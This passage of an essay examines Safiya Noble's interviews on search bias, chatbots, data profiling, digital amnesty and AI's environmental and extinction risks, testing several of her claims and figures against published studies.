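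A levy avoids most of this. Congress could charge every large search or social media company a small share of its advertising revenue without proving that any of them had hurt anybody. Noble's list of uses, mostly education and legal help, fits a levy better than damages. But a careful company would pay the same rate as a careless one, so the levy would do little to improve algorithms. Using the money to work for new laws would also be awkward, because the companies paying for it would want a say.

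On The Takeaway, Noble also argued that technology companies weaken schools and public health by avoiding tax, then sell their products to the underfunded institutions. She said the sector "for the most part doesn't pay taxes", which is an exaggeration, as the largest companies pay billions of dollars a year. If her complaint is lost tax, collecting it would be simpler than setting up a clean-up fund.

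### Digital amnesty

On Marketplace, Noble also proposed a law under which everything a person had done on the internet up to about the age of 30 "can be wiped off". She compared it to sealing juvenile court records. She was thinking aloud, and said "I don't know" before giving the age, so it would be unfair to treat this as a detailed proposal. The idea is still worth examining because it would obviously appeal to people who did foolish things online when they were young.

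Much depends on what counts as something a person has done. Deleting a person's own posts is much easier than deleting what others have written about them. European law already gives people a right to have companies erase data about them, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and archives in the public interest. But a newspaper report of a 28-year-old's fraud trial is also a record of something that person did, and an American court would almost certainly refuse to make the newspaper delete it.

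The comparison with juvenile records doesn't support an amnesty that broad either. Courts seal records that the state holds about people who were children at the time. Americans can sit in the House of Representatives at 25. Mark Zuckerberg turned 30 ten years after he launched Facebook, so a literal version of the amnesty would let him erase most of what he did online while building it. Roof was 21 when he posted the manifesto that is Noble's best evidence of how search can affect a reader.

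She would presumably make exceptions for crimes and public figures, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies. A narrower law could let people delete what they had posted when young and ask search engines to stop showing old pages in searches for their names, though the pages would stay online. That would achieve most of what she wants for an ordinary job applicant.

Noble had a stronger case for a removal campaign she already supported. She belongs to the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigned for laws against sharing sexual images of people without their consent, and she told The Takeaway that most states now had them. These laws cover a narrow kind of material that has almost no public value, and they protect people of any age.

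### Audiences and awards

More than 80 independent cinemas showed *Coded Bias* online during the pandemic, PBS broadcast it nationally, and Netflix offered it worldwide. However, no audience figures seem to be public for the PBS broadcast, the Netflix release or the NOVA programme.

The film's influence is also hard to separate from that of other events. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to the police in June 2020, months after the film showed at Sundance but before most people could have seen it. Their decisions came during mass protests over police violence and after two years of published research on the software's errors. Noble deserves little of the credit for them in any case, since her subject was search.

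Noble's awards are better evidence of what people thought of her research. Besides the 2021 MacArthur fellowship, she won the first NAACP-Archewell Digital Civil Rights Award in 2022, according to Social Science Bites. Archewell is Prince Harry and Meghan's foundation, and the couple had been citing her book since at least 2020, so this prize came partly from people who already admired her work. Neither award is evidence that a broadcast changed anyone's mind or any company's product.

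Noble's MacArthur award seems to have led to two broadcasts in October 2021. The ACLU re-ran its interview with her on 14 October as *Glitch in the Code*, now introducing her as a MacArthur fellow. Marketplace interviewed her four days later and asked what the award would do for her work. She said that big foundations had not supported her early in her career and that it had felt like pushing a boulder up a mountain. She hoped to set up a nonprofit, the Equity Engine, to support other women of colour doing similar work.

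## Interviews on chatbots and the AI industry, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and interviewers soon began asking Noble about it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Noble later told My Robot Teacher, a podcast on AI in education, that she tried it within about a day of its release and asked it about subjects she knew well. It made up citations, some of which listed real scholars in her field who don't like each other as co-authors. She said that someone without a doctorate in the subject would have had no way to tell that the citations were fake.

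In a July 2023 interview with NPR's Ailsa Chang, Noble described ChatGPT as predictive text, with no experts sorting through the material and understanding it (WYSO, *How AI could perpetuate racism, sexism and other biases in society*, 2023). She also discussed this theme on Code Switch, NPR's programme about race. WKNO's *How Does a Computer Discriminate?* (2025) describes the episode as being about the problems that arise when algorithms are used in place of human brains.

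### One answer instead of a list

Noble thinks chatbots are a worse problem than search engines because they return one answer instead of a ranked list. Wakelee-Lynch interviewed her in late 2025 for *The Questions For AI*, in Loyola Marymount University's magazine. She told him that a human-like interface presents its answer as the best of everything humanity has produced. She also argued, as she had about Google, that people trust it on harder questions because it gets dull ones right.

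Her fullest version of the argument concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing above its search results in 2024. Bender and Hanna (2024) asked her about them in *AI Overviews and Google's AdTech Empire*, an episode of their podcast. Noble said the summaries push links so far down the page, especially on a phone, that users describe looking for them at the centre of the earth. She noted that a library can hold thousands of volumes that disagree about one topic, and asked how a model selects the view it presents. She also recalled an early demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, an error that astronomers had to correct in public.

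Noble misses ranked lists, though she had spent more than a decade criticising them. A list lets readers see who wrote each page and skip the first one. Her complaint about buried links has some support. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed a summary and 15 percent when it didn't, and they clicked on a link inside the summary 1 percent of the time. Part of the gap could be because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others.

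Still, unlike a list of links, a chatbot can explain both sides of a dispute and answer follow-up questions, though it may get its sources wrong.

Noble told Social Science Bites in January 2024 that ChatGPT was a step in the wrong direction because it made advertising even harder to separate from trustworthy information. She expected advertisers' influence on search to carry over into AI summaries, and asked Bender and Hanna, "How could it not?" That is plausible for AI Overviews, which draw on Google's search results. It is less plausible for ChatGPT, because OpenAI relied on subscriptions and investors until it began testing advertisements in early 2026. Before then, advertisers could have influenced ChatGPT only indirectly, through the web pages in its training data.

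### Disclaimers

Wakelee-Lynch had expected that a model trained on so much material would repeat fewer of the errors Noble found in search. Noble replied with the example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users taught within about a day to produce racist messages. Tay is a poor guide to current systems because it kept learning from users after its release, while companies now do most of a model's training before they release it.

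Chatbots now add qualifiers to their answers, and may warn that a question leads to stereotyping. Noble thinks these disclaimers make the product seem not to discriminate, so the fault seems to lie with the person asking rather than the designers. Google did something similar when it told people upset by antisemitic results for "Jew" to search for "Jewish people".

Whether a disclaimer dodges blame depends on what follows it. In her 2016 talk, Noble objected that Dylann Roof's search for "black on white crime" gave him propaganda without the FBI statistics. A chatbot that answered the same phrase with those statistics and a warning about how white supremacists use the phrase would provide roughly the remedy she wanted. Her criticism would still apply if the chatbot gave the warning and then repeated the stereotype. She didn't give an example of either kind of answer.

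### What are we biased toward?

Noble told My Robot Teacher that if she could rewrite parts of *Algorithms of Oppression*, she would be much more explicit that "we cannot de-bias technology". She added that it is probably not worthwhile to try, because people make technology and judge the same situation differently in different countries, so there is no neutral state to aim for. She would rather ask what a system is biased toward, since people could also bias it toward civil rights or fairness.

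An example Noble used on NPR supports her point about neutrality, though she got the details wrong. She called criminal sentencing the most "life or death" use of AI and cited Julia Angwin's research on COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to Noble, Angwin's team found that Black defendants were more than four times as likely to receive very severe sentences. Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica studied risk scores, not sentences, in their 2016 research. Among defendants not charged with a new crime over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk.

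The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B appear in court, and police later rearrest 500 from Group A and 200 from Group B. In both groups, a program flags as high risk 70 percent of the people who will be rearrested, and 70 percent of its flags are correct.

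It therefore flags 500 people in Group A, 150 of them wrongly, and 200 people in Group B, 60 of them wrongly. But Group A contains only 500 people who will not be rearrested, so the program wrongly flags 30 percent of them. In Group B it wrongly flags 60 out of 800, or 7.5 percent. As long as the rearrest rates differ and the program makes mistakes, it is impossible to equalise all three measures, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most. Noble would add that police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most heavily, so the difference in rearrests partly reflects policing.

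Reducing bias can still be worthwhile. Once somebody has chosen a standard, researchers can measure how far a model departs from it. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names suggesting different races and genders. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored Black men lower. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

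*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps in interview rates, of up to 12 percent, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps appeared when the researchers added realistic details about the employer, and instructing the models not to discriminate didn't reliably remove them. So the researchers identified and neutralised the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, which brought the gap below 2.5 percent in every test.

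Models can evidently be biased in different directions on similar tasks, so Noble's question is worth asking. But answering it takes the same measurements people use to try to reduce bias, and job applicants would benefit from a smaller gap even if no system is ever neutral. Hiring also has a fairly clear standard, that the name on a CV shouldn't matter. Her point is much stronger for a request to describe Black girls, because no such standard exists there.

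### Data profiles and double consciousness

On Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023), Noble said that what kept her up at night was the data that phones collect and the predictions companies make from it, which "will foreclose opportunity". This worried her more than chatbots did.

By 2025 she was explaining this worry through "double consciousness," an idea the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois described in 1903. He meant that Black Americans know who they are but also see themselves through the eyes of a society that looks down on them. Noble told Wakelee-Lynch that data systems now do something similar to everyone. The sort of profile that makes technological redlining possible comes to represent a person more than the person does, and because it describes the past, it leaves little room for change. Her example was a system deciding whether a five-year-old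 is capable of going to college.

Wakelee-Lynch objected that Du Bois was writing about personhood, in a country that had enslaved Black people and called them less than human. An AI company might reply that it only collects data about behaviour. Noble answered that Du Bois was also challenging scientists, who had used skull measurements and photographs to decide who was fully human.

She then discussed the 2008 mortgage crisis. Wall Street used models to find people who might take out subprime mortgages, the expensive loans for borrowers with weak credit. It may not have been looking for African Americans in particular, but the data reflected how redlining and other discrimination had influenced where they lived and what they owned.

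Noble exaggerated when she said the crisis wiped out all the gains of Reconstruction and the civil rights movement, though the losses were severe. Pew found that the median wealth of Black households fell by 53 percent between 2005 and 2009, compared with 16 percent for white households. She was also wrong to say that African Americans weren't eligible for the G.I. Bill, which gave veterans help with housing and education. They were legally eligible, but officials and banks shut many of them out.

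The crisis also involved more deliberate discrimination than her example suggests. In 2012 Wells Fargo agreed to pay at least $175 million to settle US government claims that it had steered Black and Hispanic borrowers into subprime loans or charged them more than similar white borrowers. Much of the harm may therefore have come from people who could see the borrower's race.

Her answer shows that data about behaviour can reflect a history of racial discrimination, but it leaves the point about personhood largely unanswered. Double consciousness depends on knowing how others see you, and a borrower can lose money because of a lender's profile without ever seeing it. The idea fits Noble's older research better, since a girl who searched for "black girls" in 2011 saw how she was being portrayed.

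### Her figures

Noble gave several striking figures in the late 2025 interviews without naming the studies behind them, and they mostly don't hold up.

Noble told Wakelee-Lynch that the latest research shows language models are generally "a little bit more than 50 percent reliable". That figure may come from a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them, leaving 55 percent without one. But the most common problem was poor sourcing, and only 20 percent of the answers had major problems with accuracy. The study also covered only news, and one percentage can't describe a model that is nearly always right about simple facts and often wrong about obscure ones.

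Noble said on My Robot Teacher that companies were rejecting language models because they had to increase their workforce by 30 percent to check the models' mistakes. It isn't clear which study she meant. In a survey from that September by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers, 40 percent of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", or shoddy AI-generated work, in the past month. They spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. That is a significant loss of time, but far less than the equivalent of 30 percent more staff.

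Noble applied this to schools, arguing that chatbots were built for Fortune 500 companies and weren't good enough even for them. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT free to the public months before it sold a version for large businesses.

On the podcast, Noble also gave a higher figure for her own findings than she had published. She said that 80 percent of the first page of results for "black girls" was pornography, but her published count was five of the ten unpaid results plus all the advertisements. By that count, the page would have needed 15 advertisements to reach 80 percent.

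Noble's least accurate figure is for water use. She said that, according to the last study she saw, one prompt is equivalent to pouring eight glasses of water on the ground, which is about 1,900 millilitres if each glass is an American cup. In 2024 The Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated the water GPT-4 needs to write a 100-word email. The French company Mistral published an estimate in 2025 for a 400-token answer, roughly a page of text, from its own chatbot. Google's 2025 estimate is for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. The Maui News (2026) reports that the researcher Sasha Luccioni, in a talk, cited a study's estimate of a 500-millilitre bottle for 20 to 50 questions.

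| Estimate | Millilitres per prompt | Noble's figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 519 | about 4 |
| Mistral | 45 | about 40 |
| The Maui News | 10 to 25 | about 75 to 190 |
| Google | 0.26 | about 7,300 |

Google's figure leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, so it probably understates the total. Even so, none of these estimates comes close to eight glasses.

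Noble can criticise data centres without the figure. *Down the Rabbit Hole of AI*, Chiodi and Laya's interview with the researcher Tamara Kneese, argues that sums about water per query shift responsibility from companies to users. Noble's argument was stronger when she talked about people living near data centres in Memphis, who complain of pollution and asthma, because what matters to them is a site's total emissions. But she sometimes puts responsibility on users herself, as when she told Wakelee-Lynch that her students can decide whether to "burn down a tree" to have ChatGPT choose a restaurant.

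### Who benefits?

The mathematician Taiyo Inoue and the literature scholar Sarah Senk, who teach at California State University and host My Robot Teacher, told Noble that they love using language models. Inoue doubted her figure for water use because he had seen "wildly varying" estimates, and he said he was uncertain about the true environmental impact. He also asked about the potential benefits of the technology, since he thought it was here to stay.

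Noble didn't defend the figure. She said she had grown up in California and couldn't set environmental catastrophes aside, then asked what the state had gained from 50 years of Silicon Valley. She saw caterers and costumers in Los Angeles going out of business. She asked whether AI would raise teachers' wages or pay for more professors, and said she wasn't seeing the evidence.

Noble also brought up the workers in Kenya who read traumatic material so that companies can clean their training data. On Bloomberg in 2023, the presenter, Emily Chang, said that OpenAI had been accused of paying such workers less than two dollars an hour through a contractor. OpenAI's chief technology officer had told Chang that the company chose the contractor for its safety standards and had since stopped using it. Noble said technology companies had copied this use of contractors from the fashion industry.

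On the same programme, Noble responded to the idea that the genie is out of the bottle with a comparison to slavery. She said that people who lived under slavery also got their children ready for school every morning, and that slavery seemed normal to many of them, but others resisted and sought to abolish it. This drastic comparison shows that people can get rid of something that seems permanent, but not that they should get rid of chatbots.

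Inoue cited as an example of a benefit AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins and for which Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. Noble conceded there might be some good applications, but asked how they would lead to healthcare for everyone, given how much public money had gone into the research. She compared such projects to the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, describing both as incredible science whose makers took no responsibility for making it serve the public good.

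This criticism of AlphaFold is rather harsh. DeepMind put the predictions online for free, and whether patients can afford the resulting drugs depends mainly on health policy. You could make the same complaint about penicillin. But AlphaFold isn't a chatbot, so its success doesn't show that ChatGPT is worth what it costs.

The hosts had a better reply in their own experience, since Senk had told Noble that she and Inoue use chatbots to explain their fields to each other. A great many people get small benefits like this, which wouldn't show up in tax receipts or teachers' pay. After the interview, Senk concluded that people should keep using the technology but push for worker protections and energy and water standards. She saw no reason the Memphis data centre had to pollute so much.

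### Public interest search and careers

Noble's alternative is public interest search, which she proposed at the end of her book. These search tools would follow librarians' standards and carry no advertising. On Social Science Bites, she described people still using Google for shopping but using engines curated by librarians, scholars and teachers for reliable information. She told My Robot Teacher that public interest search would differ from commercial search much as public media differ from corporate media.

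Something like this already exists for medicine. The US National Library of Medicine runs MedlinePlus, which gives patients health information without advertisements. Noble says health is among the most common subjects people search for, so it is a sensible place to start. It is harder to see how librarians could curate everything else. Before Google, people edited directories of websites by hand, and Noble admitted to Bender and Hanna that nobody really wants to go back to the printed guides to web addresses of that time. She also didn't say who would pay for the curation.

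She had a clearer idea of who might build such tools. With Jessica Peake of UCLA's law school, she surveyed undergraduates about careers in public interest technology. Many wanted to work for nonprofits, governments or schools but couldn't find courses or degrees to prepare them. They also didn't want to earn a tenth of what Meta would pay them. Noble wants universities to offer degrees in data and society, and investors to back companies that protect privacy and rights. She believes these companies would be profitable because the public wants their products. The degrees look easier to achieve than the investment, because the need to persuade investors suggests that the companies may be less profitable than she expects.

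### Warnings of human extinction

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That August, Rolling Stone featured Noble in *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, alongside Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and two other critics of the industry. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) also labeled her as one of those concerned with harms that AI is already causing, as opposed to people who fear the end of the world.

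Noble seems to have said very little on record about extinction. The subject didn't come up in her NPR interview seven weeks after the statement, or in her interviews with Social Science Bites, Wakelee-Lynch and My Robot Teacher. She called technology products "dangerous to humanity" on Bloomberg, but she meant that they take away people's creativity, agency and opportunities. On 9 June 2026 she was the guest on Dreaming Against the Machine (2026), a podcast by the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker. Becker lists the episode's topics as algorithms that reproduce systemic bias and how to get a better technology industry.

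In *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?*, Harriot (2026) interviewed Noble about extinction that September. He asked whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism, and summed up her view as "we might not have to choose." This suggests that she sees AI as connected to the other three, but the wording is his and doesn't show how likely she thinks extinction is.

At the end of My Robot Teacher, Noble came closest to giving an argument about whether AI could overpower people. She said that language models can only learn from what has already happened and will never have human creativity, which should remind us that they aren't smarter than we are. If so, people would have less reason to fear this. But learning from the past doesn't limit a system to repeating it. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, then predicted millions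 that they hadn't. And a technology doesn't have to be smarter than people to endanger them, as her own example of nuclear weapons shows.
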